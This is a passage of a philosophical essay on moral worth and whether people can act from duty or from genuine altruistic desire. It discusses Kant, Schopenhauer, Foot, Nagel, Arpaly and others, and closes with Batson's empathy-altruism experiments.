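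Fahmy (2010), in *Kantian Practical Love*, gives feeling a larger role. She argues that the duty of practical love is a duty to change oneself by cultivating a disposition to be glad when others do well and a desire to help them. She rejects Robert Johnson's view that practical love is a kind of respect, and Paul Guyer and Allen Wood's view that it is a policy of doing good. Kant says that we owe people respect but not love, which is why they should be grateful for our help but not for our respect, and this is a good answer to Johnson. Against Guyer and Wood, she argues that a policy of doing good is already a separate duty on Kant's list, so practical love would be the same duty under another name. This argument is weaker because Kant's terms overlap, and in one place he glosses "active, practical benevolence" as beneficence.

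Fahmy's best argument comes from what Kant says about envy and malice. He condemns the feelings themselves, whether or not a person acts on them. A man might volunteer at a hospice every Thursday and be secretly annoyed whenever a patient has a good day. He follows his policy of helping perfectly, but we would hardly say he has made the patients' happiness his end. Korsgaard had suggested that the right feelings come naturally once a person has really adopted the end. Fahmy replies that they may not, and that working on them is part of adopting it.

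She distinguishes this disposition from sympathy in the narrow sense. A man with a benevolent disposition may be glad to read that rain has fallen on a distant country after a drought, though he is not sharing anyone's feelings.

If Fahmy is right, good feeling is part of virtue for Kant, and Schiller got much of what he wanted. But that would not show that acting from a feeling earns moral credit. Beiser thinks Kant left room for this too. He argues that Kant denied credit to kind feelings because they are gifts of nature, and that this reason does not apply to feelings a person has worked for years to acquire. Kant never drew this conclusion, and it conflicts with his 1785 account of moral worth.

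It is also unclear whether Kant saw love as a mere feeling to begin with. In the *Religion* he divides love into benevolence and "complacence", an old word for taking pleasure in something, and says that both must be rational. Walschots (2023), in *The Rationality of Love*, traces this division to Hutcheson, whose German translator had used the same terms. Hutcheson had counted benevolence and self-love as the two ultimate desires. Walschots argues that love is rational for Kant in the sense that only a being who can use concepts and draw inferences can feel it. This seems right for the father, who could not want his daughter to recover unless he understood that she was ill. But a man also needs concepts to envy his neighbour, so being rational in this sense does not show that love deserves credit.

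### Schopenhauer on compassion

Schopenhauer wrote *On the Basis of Morality* for a prize offered by the Royal Danish Society of Sciences. Nobody else entered, but the Society refused him the prize in 1840. His criticism of Kant fills almost a third of the work, as Welchman notes in *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*.

Schopenhauer thought that Kant had started in the wrong place. Instead of asking what law would bind all rational beings, we should look for actions that people really regard as having moral worth, and then find out what moves people to do them. He agreed with Kant that a selfish motive destroys moral worth. He disagreed about what is left when we take the selfish motives away. His argument runs roughly as follows:

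1. Every action needs a sufficient motive.
2. Every motive has to do with someone's well-being or suffering.
3. That person is either the one who acts or somebody else.
4. If a person ultimately acts for his own good, his action is egoistic and has no moral worth.
5. Therefore an action has moral worth only if the person does it purely for the good of someone else.

Schopenhauer defined egoism so broadly that it included giving to beggars for a reward in heaven, to think well of oneself, or to perfect one's own character. He divided human motives into egoism, which seeks one's own good without limit, malice, which seeks the suffering of others, and compassion, which seeks their good. He thought malice could be as disinterested as compassion. Kant had mentioned wars fought only for slaughter, but thought that the victors enjoyed their own superiority. Schopenhauer concluded that, of the three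 motives, only compassion is a source of moral worth.

A follower of Kant should reject step 2. A man who returns a borrowed book because he promised to may not be thinking of anybody's well-being, and Schopenhauer rules out his motive without examining it. Schopenhauer says that a person who obeys an absolute command must be afraid of what will happen if he doesn't. That may be true of commands from a powerful stranger, but Kant held that we give the moral law to ourselves.

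Schopenhauer did not prove that people act from compassion either. He admitted that we observe only actions, never motives. His chief example was Arnold von Winkelried, a Swiss hero who is said to have asked his comrades to look after his wife and children before he gathered the enemy's spears into his body. Schopenhauer could not believe that such a man had a selfish purpose. His only reply to people who could was that ethics would then be a subject without an object, like astrology. Kant would have found this too easy, since he thought self-love might secretly motivate a great sacrifice.

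Schopenhauer's description of compassion is better than his proof. He held that we know the sufferer is the one in pain and feel the pain as his, and he denied that we do this by imagining ourselves in his place. He also saw that compassion comes and goes. A decent person, he thought, doesn't wait to feel it each time but forms a principle of harming nobody and sticks to it. The principle works like a reservoir filled from a spring that does not always flow. This brings Schopenhauer closer to Kant than he would have liked, and it partly answers Kant's worry that a man's sympathy may fail when someone needs his help.

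Schopenhauer was less convincing when he claimed that only suffering arouses our direct concern, and that the happiness of others doesn't move us unless they are close to us or we have pitied them before. People are often pleased to see a child they have never met delighted with a kite.

### If the sufferer is really oneself

Schopenhauer thought the great mystery of ethics was how another person's pain can move me as directly as my own. He answered that I must in some way identify with the other person, so that the difference between us partly disappears. His explanation for this was metaphysical. He followed Kant in holding that space and time belong to the way things appear to us, and he argued that there can be many separate individuals only in space and time, so in reality we are all one. On this view, a compassionate person recognizes himself in the sufferer, even if he can't put this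 into words, while an egoist mistakenly believes that a gulf divides him from everyone else.

This seems to undermine his theory of moral worth. If the beggar is really me, then helping him is helping myself, and by step 4 my action has no moral worth.

The objection is incomplete as it stands. Like May's man at the mirror, Winkelried could have had an altruistic desire as long as he believed he was saving others, even if Schopenhauer is right that there are no other people. But Schopenhauer cannot fully accept this defence, because he thinks the compassionate man dimly recognises that there are no other people. To the extent that the man helps the beggar *because* he sees himself in the beggar, he seems to be looking after himself.

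Schopenhauer could answer the charge of egoism by saying that egoism means caring about one individual more than others, and that a person who has realised individuals are not really separate no longer has a self to favour. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that he is altruistic, because step 5 required him to act for someone else, and if individuals are not separate, there is no other person to act for.

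Schopenhauer should have left the metaphysics out. He thought I could be directly concerned with another person's good only if I identified with that person. But he had just described malice, in which a man wants someone else to suffer for its own sake. The malicious man does not identify with his victim, and if he did, he would presumably stop. So by Schopenhauer's own account, a person can care directly about what happens to someone he sees as entirely separate. Hume had already argued that anyone who accepts this of hatred should accept it of friendship too. Whether people who help others do feel a oneness with them is a separate question, which psychologists began to test in the 1990s.

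## The defence of benevolent desire since 1970 and the Kantian replies

Schopenhauer thought he needed metaphysics to explain how one person can care directly about the good of another. The philosophers who sided with him against Kant in the 1970s thought this needed little explanation. In their view, people plainly do care about each other, and Kant had given no good reason to deny them moral credit for it. Kant's defenders reexamined what it means to act from duty, and some concluded that it allows affection a larger role than Schopenhauer would have believed.

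### Foot's charitable man

According to Kant, a hypothetical imperative applies to a person because of something he wants. For example, a man should warm the jug only if he likes his coffee hot. A categorical imperative applies to him whatever he wants. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot remarked that even philosophers who rejected much of Kant's ethics thought he had established this, but she argued that he had not.

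Part of her argument was about motives:

1. Kant held that people act for their own pleasure or happiness whenever they do not act out of respect for the moral law.
2. If that were true, a person who acted only on hypothetical imperatives would do right only when it suited him.
3. But it is false. Quite apart from duty, a man may care about the suffering of others and want to help.
4. If he wants, "quite simply, their good", he has the end that belongs to the virtue of charity.
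5. His motive then leads him to act charitably because of what it aims at, and not by luck.
6. So he can have the virtue of charity without accepting any categorical imperative.

Scholars dispute the first step, but Foot's conclusion does not depend on it. Even if Kant knew that inclinations can aim at other people's good, he still needed another reason to deny them worth. His main reason was that an inclination agrees with duty only by chance, and Foot answers this in step 5. Honesty may happen to help a man's career, she wrote, but "charitable actions do not happen to further the good of others."

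Foot was defending a different sort of kind person from the one to whom Kant had denied moral worth. By her strict standard, a charitable person must not be seeking a reputation, or even "a gratifying role helping others." The cheerful helper Kant described in 1785, who delighted in other people's contentment so far as it was his own work, might well fail this standard. The father who sits up with his sick daughter meets it if he would be just as glad for a nurse to cure her.

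In an earlier version of the paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, Foot also separated wanting something from feeling inclined to do what it requires, and wrote that "a morality of inclination would not get off the ground." Someone who wants to be a decent philosopher has to get out of bed and work, whether or not she feels like it.

This is a problem for Kant's example of the grieving man. Kant assumed that once the man's sympathy had gone, only duty could move him to help. But he may feel nothing for his neighbours and still want them to be all right, as an exhausted parent still wants the baby fed. Kant would have to show that this wish is really either a feeling or a sense of duty.

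### Justice, honesty and the man who stops caring

Foot finds justice and honesty harder to explain than charity, because they have no single end comparable to charity's end, the good of others. She suggested that a just man loves truth and liberty and wants everyone to be treated with a certain minimum of respect, and that an honest man cares about the good that honest dealing does. Even when he can foresee no good from telling the truth, he may tell it because he wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours.

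That last wish is believable, but, much like the wish to keep one's word, it is neither egoistic nor altruistic. Foot's moral man therefore has several independent attachments, only some of which are altruistic desires.

A follower of Kant will object that if this man stops caring, he still ought to care. Foot agreed that we can correctly say so, but she denied that this gives him a reason. A man who sees no reason to be moral, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency." She compared morality with etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it is nonsense, yet nobody supposes that he must have a reason to obey it. Foot looked for something more in moral requirements and suspected that they differ from etiquette largely in how strictly we teach them.

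She thought people cling to the categorical imperative because they fear that others, or they themselves, will stop caring. She compared them with the people of Leningrad during the German siege, who as far as she knew were not troubled by the thought that only the devotion of their fellow citizens stood between them and the Germans. She proposed that we think of moral people as volunteers who have joined together to fight injustice and oppression.

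Foot's comparison with the defenders of Leningrad is less reassuring than she hoped. The Soviet authorities punished desertion and defeatist talk, so the city did not rely on volunteers alone. Volunteers can also stop volunteering. If a father stops loving his daughter and has nothing to gain from looking after her, then on Foot's 1972 view he may have no reason to get up when she cries, though we can still call him a bad father. Cases like this make Kant's Theorem I persuasive, and Foot accepted this consequence of her view. But her argument about charity is unaffected, because a man can have a virtue while he cares about others even if nothing requires him to go on caring.

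Foot eventually changed her mind about whether moral reasons depend on desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018, substantially revised August 2026), readers often overlook that even in 1972 she thought self-interest gives everyone reasons, whatever they happen to want. Her position was therefore lopsided, because she thought moral reasons did depend on what people want. In a 2002 interview, published in Voorhoeve's *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she said it had been "brash" of her to make reasons depend on desires. She asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who does not care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. If we call him silly, she argued, we are already judging him by something other than what he cares about. She then found it very hard to see why prudence should be part of rationality if justice and charity are not.

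Foot said she changed her mind because of the American philosopher Warren Quinn, who asked why anyone should value practical rationality so highly if it allowed people to act despicably. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she held that someone who ignores moral reasons has a defective will, much as an owl with poor night vision has a defect, because human beings need justice and charity. Three years later she wrote about a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. She said that a theory is at fault if it casts doubt on whether his choice was rational.

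On this later view, the father who has stopped caring does have a reason to get up but fails to see it. Foot had moved closer to Kant on the authority of morality but not on motives, since her later view does not require her to say that a charitable man is really seeking his own pleasure, or that only respect for a law deserves credit.

### Nagel on the wasp and McDowell on seeing reasons

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already compared concern for others with prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A man who will move to Rome next spring has a reason to start learning Italian now, even if he has no present desire to. Once he signs up for lessons, we can say he wants to learn, but this may mean only that he is acting on that reason. Some desires, like hunger, come over us, while we have others because we have seen a reason for something. Nagel thought that concern for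 other people could arise in the second way.

By altruism Nagel did not mean anything heroic. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, by the American philosopher Adrian Piper, quotes his examples of "mundane considerateness", such as telling a man that he has a flat tire or that there is a wasp on his hamburger. The chapter *Nagel's Internalism* explains that in pure altruism one person's interest directly influences what another person does, because that interest is itself a reason for the other to act. Here are two accounts of the wasp:

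- general desire that people not be hurt → sight of the wasp → desire that he not be stung → warning
- sight of the wasp → recognition of a reason to warn him → desire that he not be stung → warning

Both accounts include an altruistic desire, provided that the person wants to spare the other man a sting for that man's own sake. In the second account, Nagel's, no prior desire is needed to produce this altruistic desire. The prospect of pleasure does not have to come first either, so Kant's 1788 argument about self-love does not apply.

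Nagel also wanted to show that everyone has such reasons. He argued that if somebody stands on your gouty toe, you not only dislike it but resent it, because you think he has a reason to move. That reason cannot be that the toe is *yours*, since whose toe it is makes no special difference to him. It must be that the toe is somebody's, so you have the same reason to move when you are standing on his. A person who denies this fails to see himself as one person among others who are equally real.

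According to Piper, Nagel hoped to make such principles as inescapable as the laws of logic. It is doubtful that he succeeded. A follower of Hume can say that the victim simply wants the man to move, and that thinking of oneself as one person among others changes nothing unless one already cares about the others. Egoists can also say that Nagel's account of the wasp starts with a desire for one's own comfort. But Nagel did show that the lack of a prior benevolent desire is not evidence of a selfish one.

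John McDowell used a similar idea against Foot in 1978, and Bakhurst (2022) explains and defends McDowell's reply in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. If my remark has embarrassed someone, I have a reason to apologise, and seeing this properly can be enough to move me to do it. My desire to apologise then follows from the way I see the situation. On this view, a callous man misses something about the situation that a kind man sees, so they differ in more than what they want.

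This answers Kant's worry that the kind man does right only by accident, since he acts as he does because he sees what the situation requires. But some people seem to see this and still do nothing. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, describes a woman, Mary, who knows that she promised to return a friend's book and that the friend will be upset without it, but who does not go to the post office because it is freezing outside. McDowell would say that her wish to stay warm has clouded her view. That may be true of some people in her position, but he gives little reason to think it must be true of all of them.

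McDowell also held that when a virtuous person sees that she must do something, the reasons against it are silenced, meaning that they count for nothing rather than being outweighed. Kant had used the same metaphor when he wrote that inclinations fall dumb before the law. Critics think this sets too high a standard, but Bakhurst answers that a virtuous person can vividly understand the attractions of adultery without regarding them as a reason for it. He adds that only sufficiently serious moral reasons silence others, and that a trivial lie may sometimes be justified. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* points out that if McDowell is wrong, doing right can involve a real loss, and a good person may justifiably feel bad about it.

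### The hospital visitor and the drowning wife

Foot, Nagel and McDowell were defending other motives, but two further critics objected to duty itself. In 1976 the American philosopher Michael Stocker imagined that you are in hospital, bored and restless as you recover from a long illness, when Smith visits. You are delighted and tell him he is a good friend. He protests that he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it.

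The British philosopher Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man had "one thought too many" if he saved her both because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, since she might have hoped that the first reason would be enough.

Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, separates these complaints. Stocker objects that a dutiful person may treat someone he loves as an occasion for fulfilling a responsibility. Williams's example suggests that the thought of duty can make an action worse. The complaint also applies to acting from reason. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes the American philosopher Alan Goldman, who says that his family would be repelled if he provided for them mainly because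 he thought it rational.

Kantians have a fair answer to Stocker. As Korsgaard pointed out, a person who helps from duty can aim directly at the other's good. A better Smith would have made your comfort his end and noticed that you were bored. Herman supports this answer in her lecture *Duty and Deontology*. She treats duty as a principle that expresses a value and guides deliberation, and she rejects the idea that a moral person is finished after picking and performing the required action.

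Even the better Smith might disappoint you, since you hoped he had come because he likes you. Your complaint may be about his friendship rather than his morals. Kant said that amiable actions deserve praise even if they lack moral worth, and some of his followers would say the same of the husband. He acted from love, which is admirable, and he doesn't need moral credit as well. But that makes moral credit less important than Kant thought, and if we would think worse of the husband for having the motive that earns it, we may wonder why he should want it.

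### Duty in the background

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Henson suggested that Kant might have had two ideas of moral worth, and named them after military documents. An army issues a battle citation to a soldier who fought well against heavy odds. On the battle-citation model, an action might earn moral worth only when a person does it from duty with no help from inclination, like the grieving man. This does not mean that people should wish to lose their sympathy, just as soldiers need not wish for more battles to earn more citations. A fitness report records whether a soldier is in good condition. On the fitness-report model, an action has moral worth if the sense of duty was present and would have been enough by itself, even if sympathy was present too.

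Foot's view closely resembles the battle-citation model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she held that a condition such as depression can increase the virtue a man needs to act well, but does not make him more virtuous than someone who has an easier time.

The fitness report would satisfy many of Kant's critics, because it gives moral worth to a warm-hearted woman who would have helped anyway. Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, took Henson's proposals seriously but disagreed. Isserow explains that Herman worried because duty and sympathy may agree in one situation but conflict in another. If a man's sense of duty is strong enough to make him visit a sick friend when nothing opposes it, but too weak to stop him from lying for that friend in court, then it is partly luck that he does right when he visits.

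Herman proposed that we ask which motive a person acted on, not which motives he had. A man may be fond of his neighbour and still help her only because he ought to, if he does not make his fondness his reason. This relies on Kant's view that an incentive moves us only when we adopt it into a maxim. Anyone who thinks of desires as forces will find it puzzling that a desire could favour an action and contribute nothing to it. Isserow thinks the proposal fails even on Kant's own view of motives. Herman's proposal allows good people to have warm feelings, but critics wanted them to be able to *act* on those feelings.

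Herman also described duty as a "limiting condition", which restricts how a person pursues her ends without telling her which ends to pursue. In Isserow's example, Beth helps her friend John move house because she is fond of him, but she would not go if there had been a disaster nearby and the rescuers needed her medical skills. Marcia Baron likewise argued in a 1995 book that we should filter our feelings instead of acting on them with no thought of what is right. For Baron, duty is chiefly a background commitment, and a person need not think of it each time she does someone a kindness.

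Some Kantians conclude that an action can have moral worth when love or sympathy prompts it and duty serves as a filter against wrongdoing. Isserow argues that this does not solve both problems, although it seems to let Beth act from affection and the husband dive in at once. If the filter requires the husband to judge that the rescue is permissible, he still has Williams's extra thought, however quickly. If duty intervenes only when he is about to do wrong, it did nothing when he saved his wife, and it is hard to see how it could give that action moral worth.

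A Kantian might reply that the husband's sense of duty reflects well on him even when it does not have to restrain him, because he would not have pushed a child out of the lifeboat to make room for his wife. That seems right, but it is a judgement about his character, and Isserow thinks a theory of moral worth should also assess particular actions. She leaves open the more modest view that acting from duty is sufficient for moral worth but not necessary.

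### Helping the art thief

Herman's best-known example tests step 5 of Foot's argument. Late at night, a sympathetic man sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and immediately wants to help him, but the stranger is stealing a work of art. Herman concludes that sympathy leads people to do right only when circumstances happen to be favourable.

Whether this counts against benevolent desire depends on what the helper knows and whom he cares about. If he thinks the stranger works for the museum, a man acting from duty could make the same mistake, because he would also believe he was helping an honest worker. Herman might say that the dutiful man has a reason to ask questions, but so does Foot's charitable man. Foot thought a truly benevolent person will take the trouble to learn first aid, because someone who wants people to be well wants to know how to help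 them. The charitable man would want to know what is in the crate for the same reason.

The helper may instead see that it is a burglary, but feel partial sympathy because the thief is sweating in front of him while the people who would miss the picture are asleep. Weber (2003), in *The Motive of Duty and the Nature of Emotions*, considers whether "proper" sympathy would extend to the thief at all, and compares it with "proper" parental love, which wants a child to learn to fend for herself. He is inclined to think it too harsh to forbid all sympathy for wrongdoers. We may feel it, but should not let it make us accomplices. If the crate fell on the thief, for example, we should pull him out and then call the police.

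An appeal to "proper" sympathy can be too easy, since a Kantian will suspect that "proper" just means "in agreement with duty". But the helper can become less partial without a moral principle if he thinks of the night guard who will lose her job and cares about her too.

The case is hardest for Foot if the helper is neither ignorant nor partial. Suppose the thief needs the money for his child's operation, and the picture is a minor sketch that the museum has kept in a cupboard for decades and will never miss. A man who knew all the facts and wanted only the good of everyone concerned might help carry the crate. If helping would still be wrong, ignorance and partiality cannot explain why. The explanation would be that the sketch belongs to the museum, and that the good of others is not the only thing that makes actions right.

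Step 5 is therefore true of charity but not of right action in general. Even though a charitable man does not help people by accident, his help may be right only by accident. Foot could accept this, because she never thought that charity was the only virtue. Her good man also cares about justice, which stops him from helping at the museum door. On her account, benevolence can go wrong because of what it is a desire *for*, and another desire can correct it.

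Kantians can still ask why the man's love of justice prevails over his pity. If it happens to be stronger on this occasion, his honesty is as much a matter of luck as the sympathetic man's help. Foot could answer that he is committed to justice whatever he feels like doing, as the philosopher is committed to her work. But this commitment functions almost exactly as Herman's limiting condition does. Foot in 1972 and Herman differ over whether a rational person could lack it, and the example of the art thief does not help us decide that.

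It is also unclear how much reliability should matter. Weber points out that duty could be fallible and still be better than sympathy. A fair comparison would have to consider both conscientious people with bad principles and kind people with bad judgment.

### Huckleberry Finn and the right reasons

Arpaly disagrees with both sides about what gives an action moral worth. She argues that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if he does it for the reasons that make it right, even if he does not think of them as moral reasons. She compares Kant's shopkeeper with someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the love of scandal. That reader has chosen a great novel, but for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes it great.

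She uses two cases to show that a concern to do right is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. Ron is an extremist who believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not wrong to kill other people. He would very much like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing from what he takes to be duty, but he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

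In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he cannot do it, and concludes that he is a bad boy. In Arpaly's reading, Huck's time on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. It is right to help Jim because he is a person, so Huck deserves praise for an action that he thinks is wrong.

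Huck is a more awkward case for Kant than the sympathetic helper. He believes it is his duty to betray his friend, and a limiting condition that relied on his own moral judgment would have stopped him from doing right. A Kantian can say that Huck has the wrong principles and that his real duty was to help. But Kant thought that ordinary people could easily tell right from wrong by using his principle, and Huck deliberates as honestly as he can and still gets it badly wrong.

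Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), defended a similar view, that an action has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that morally justify it. She denied that moral worth also requires that the person would have done right in other circumstances. A fanatical dog-lover might risk his life to rescue strangers, though he would have left them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. That is a fault in him, but his action still has moral worth. If she is right, a sympathetic man can earn credit for helping an honest museum worker with a crate, even if he would have helped a thief on another night. Arpaly thinks people deserve more praise the more deeply they care about what matters.

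On these theories, the father can earn moral credit by acting from love. He sits up with his daughter because she is ill and needs him, and that is also the reason he ought to do so.

The main objection is that this readmits the luck Kant wanted to exclude. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2016 that an action has moral worth only if the person is concerned to do right and *knows* that the action is right. A woman might drive a friend to the station because the friend will otherwise miss her train. This is a good reason, and today it makes the lift right, but if she hasn't considered whether anybody needs her more, she is lucky that nobody does. On Sliwa's account, Huck's action has moral worth only if he somehow knows that it is right. People do know things that they can't state, such as the grammar of their own language, but Arpaly insists that Huck doesn't believe, even tacitly, that his action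 is right.

Zoë Johnson King objected in 2020 that people like Huck do the right thing only by accident, even if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Similarly, a man might buy his wife yellow roses because he likes the colour, and they might turn out to be her favourite flowers, which she loves for their colour too. He chose them for the feature that makes them her favourite, but he bought her favourite flowers only by accident. He would get credit for buying her favourite flowers only if he had been trying to please her.

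Johnson King is correct that Huck was not trying to do right, and we should not praise him as though he was. But it does not follow that he deserves no moral praise. The husband gets less credit because he was not thinking of his wife's pleasure, which was what mattered, whereas Huck was thinking of Jim, who was what mattered on the raft. Those who consider concern for rightness more important than concern for people will side with Johnson King, while those who think rightness matters largely because people do will side with Arpaly. On Isserow's modest position, we can give credit to both Huck and Kant's cold man.

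Arpaly's praise still depends on what moved Huck. The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted and could not bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would then deserve no moral credit. An egoist would say that Huck protected Jim to spare himself the distress of betraying him, just as Lincoln said he had rescued the piglets for his own peace of mind.

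## Batson's experiments on empathy and helping, from 1981

Psychologists can test whether people help someone for that person's sake or to spare themselves the distress of not helping, by changing the situation and seeing what they do. Readers of Mark Twain cannot do this with Huck, so they cannot find out which motive led him to protect Jim. Daniel Batson, of the University of Kansas, published experiments of this kind in 1981, and psychologists carried out more than twenty over the next ten years.

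In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) wrote that psychologists had long assumed that people help others ultimately to benefit themselves. They admitted that this assumption has the advantage of being simple, since it explains everything people do by one kind of motive. Hume had complained about the same love of simplicity in 1751, but he had only everyday observation as evidence against it.

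### How to tell which desire is ultimate

Batson and Shaw explain their method with a story about two co-workers. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who is homely but rich. Frank wonders whether she has fallen for him or hopes he will take her to a concert at the weekend. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so he cannot tell which is true. At lunchtime, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets to the concert. If she then walks past Frank and invites John, Frank learns that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

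In the morning Suzie needed Frank to get to the concert, but once she had the tickets that afternoon, she could go without him. If she wanted only the concert, she no longer had a reason to be nice to him. People stop using a means once they have an easier way to get what they ultimately want.

Suppose instead that Suzie had still been attentive to Frank after lunch. He could have concluded that the concert was not her motive, but not that she loved him, since she might have wanted his money. An experiment of this kind can rule out a selfish motive only if somebody has thought of that motive and found a way to test for it.

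Batson and Shaw did not measure altruism by how much a person gives up. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want to escape the guilt he would feel if his comrades died, and the glory he can expect grows with the cost. They asked instead what would satisfy the person. Someone who sees a stranger in trouble might have any of these desires:

- **To win praise or feel proud of herself.** She has to help, though it may be enough to try.
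- **To avoid blame or guilt.** She can help, let someone else help, or find a good excuse.
- **To end her own distress.** She can help, let someone else help, or get away.
- **To end the stranger's suffering.** She can help or let someone else help, but it is no use getting away.

Hobbes could perhaps have eased his pain over the old beggar just as well by crossing the street, and Batson's early experiments gave people a similar choice between helping and getting away.

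### Empathic concern and personal distress

Batson thought that altruistic desires often come from empathic concern, which he often just calls empathy. This is the sympathetic, compassionate, tender or softhearted feeling people may have when they see someone in need. They may also feel alarmed, upset, worried or disturbed, which he calls personal distress. *Distress and empathy* reviews evidence that these emotions are distinct and motivate people in different ways. The father who sits up with his sick daughter probably feels both. Her fever frightens him, and he feels tender towards her because she is miserable.

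According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern produces an altruistic desire, and the stronger the concern, the stronger the desire. Personal distress produces only a desire to feel better, so Batson agrees with Hobbes about people who are merely upset. Under this hypothesis, someone who feels empathic concern may still not help, because she may want something else more, and people without empathic concern may help for other reasons.

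Psychologists have used the word "empathy" for several things, including understanding what another person feels and feeling the same thing oneself. Batson and Shaw use it for what Hume and Adam Smith called compassion. They think this emotion is usually unpleasant when the other person is suffering, so an egoist can argue that people may help in order to relieve their own discomfort. Batson and Shaw hold that this relief is only a by-product of helping.

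Batson and Shaw think that people feel empathic concern when they see someone in need and imagine how that person is affected. They quote a passage in which Adam Smith consoles a man who has lost his only son. Smith imagines what he would feel if he were that man, rather than what he would feel if he lost a son of his own, so his grief is "entirely upon your account." Batson and Shaw add that imagining oneself in the same trouble can help, but that some people get so absorbed in their own imagined reactions that they forget about the person in need.

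To test the hypothesis, experimenters needed to raise empathic concern in some people but not in others. In 1969 the psychologist Ezra Stotland asked some people to imagine how a person felt during what they believed was a painful medical procedure, and asked others only to watch the person's movements. Those who imagined the person's feelings reported more empathy and showed more physiological arousal.

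Another method is to make the sufferer seem similar to the observer. Dennis Krebs found in 1975 that people who watched someone like themselves in pain were more aroused, felt worse while they waited for the pain to begin, and were more willing to make some sacrifice to help. Batson used this method in his first experiment.

People who feel empathic concern are more likely to help. Nancy Eisenberg and Paul Miller combined the results of many studies in 1987 and found that empathy and helping tend to go together. John Dovidio and his colleagues reported in 1990 that the effect can be specific. They told people about one of two problems in a young woman's life. Those who imagined how she felt about it were more willing to help her, but only with that problem.

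Egoists can accept all of this. People may help someone they feel sorry for because they have learned that others will praise them for it, or because they just want to stop feeling sorry.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson and four colleagues tested the second of these suggestions in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student came to the laboratory to watch another student, Elaine, over what she believed was closed-circuit television. The experimenters asked her to form an impression of how Elaine performed under unpleasant conditions. Elaine tried to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. In fact, Elaine was working with the experimenters, and the student was watching a scripted recording.

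Elaine obviously found the shocks very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. Martha suggested that the student watching might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would.

The experimenters made escape easy for some students and difficult for others. They told some that they could leave if they refused, and told the others that if they refused, they would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials.

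They also gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half of the students read answers very similar to their own from several weeks earlier, which should have raised their empathic concern. The other half read very different answers.

If the high-empathy students only wanted to end their own distress, most of them should have left when they were free to go. If they wanted Elaine to stop suffering, leaving would not achieve that, so they should have helped whether or not they were free to go. On either hypothesis, the low-empathy students should have left if they could. Forty-four women took part, eleven in each condition. The proportions in the last column come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on moral psychology.

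| Condition | Expected helping if students want to end their own distress | Expected helping if empathic concern is altruistic | Students who agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Low | Low | 18% (2 of 11) |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | High | High | 64% (7 of 11) |
| High empathy, easy escape | Low | High | 91% (10 of 11) |
| High empathy, difficult escape | High or very high | High | 82% (9 of 11) |

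The low-empathy students behaved as Lincoln said he had with the piglets. Seven of eleven helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only two did when they could leave. The chance to leave therefore made a difference to people who mainly wanted to spare themselves. If it had not, we could learn little from the fact that the high-empathy students stayed.

Ten of the eleven high-empathy students took the shocks when they were free to leave, and nine did when they were not. A difference of one person is too small to show that they were keener to help when they could leave. The important comparison is between these ten and the two low-empathy students who took the shocks when they were free to leave. Although the groups were small, this difference is hard to attribute to chance.

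A more serious doubt about the questionnaire is that a student who read that Elaine shared her values may have liked Elaine more, or thought that she herself would look worse if she abandoned someone so similar. In later experiments, Batson and his colleagues therefore raised empathic concern in other ways, and in some they simply measured it. They also varied the kind of need and the way of escaping. According to Batson and Shaw, an easy escape still reduced helping only among people who felt more personal distress than empathic concern.

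### When the shocks were clearly painful

In 1983, Batson and his colleagues reported an experiment meant to break this pattern. They told the students that anyone who changed places would get the highest of four levels of shock, which was "clearly painful but not harmful." This time even students who reported a good deal of empathic concern were less likely to help if they could easily leave.

A better explanation than egoism is that high-empathy students want the sufferer to be spared, but want even more to avoid severe pain themselves. If those in the earlier experiments had wanted only to stop feeling bad, as an egoist may claim, they should have left Elaine to her milder shocks too. Batson and Shaw hold that a person with an altruistic desire still looks for the least burdensome way to satisfy it, and may do nothing if every way is too burdensome.

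This doesn't yet explain why high-empathy students were more willing to take the painful shocks when they could not leave. If fear of pain outweighed their concern when they could leave, it might seem that it should also have done so when they could not. Batson and Shaw think that altruistic and egoistic desires add up when they favour the same action. A student who had to keep watching could want to change places both for the sufferer's sake and because she could not bear to watch any more. Together, these desires might outweigh her fear even if her concern alone did not.

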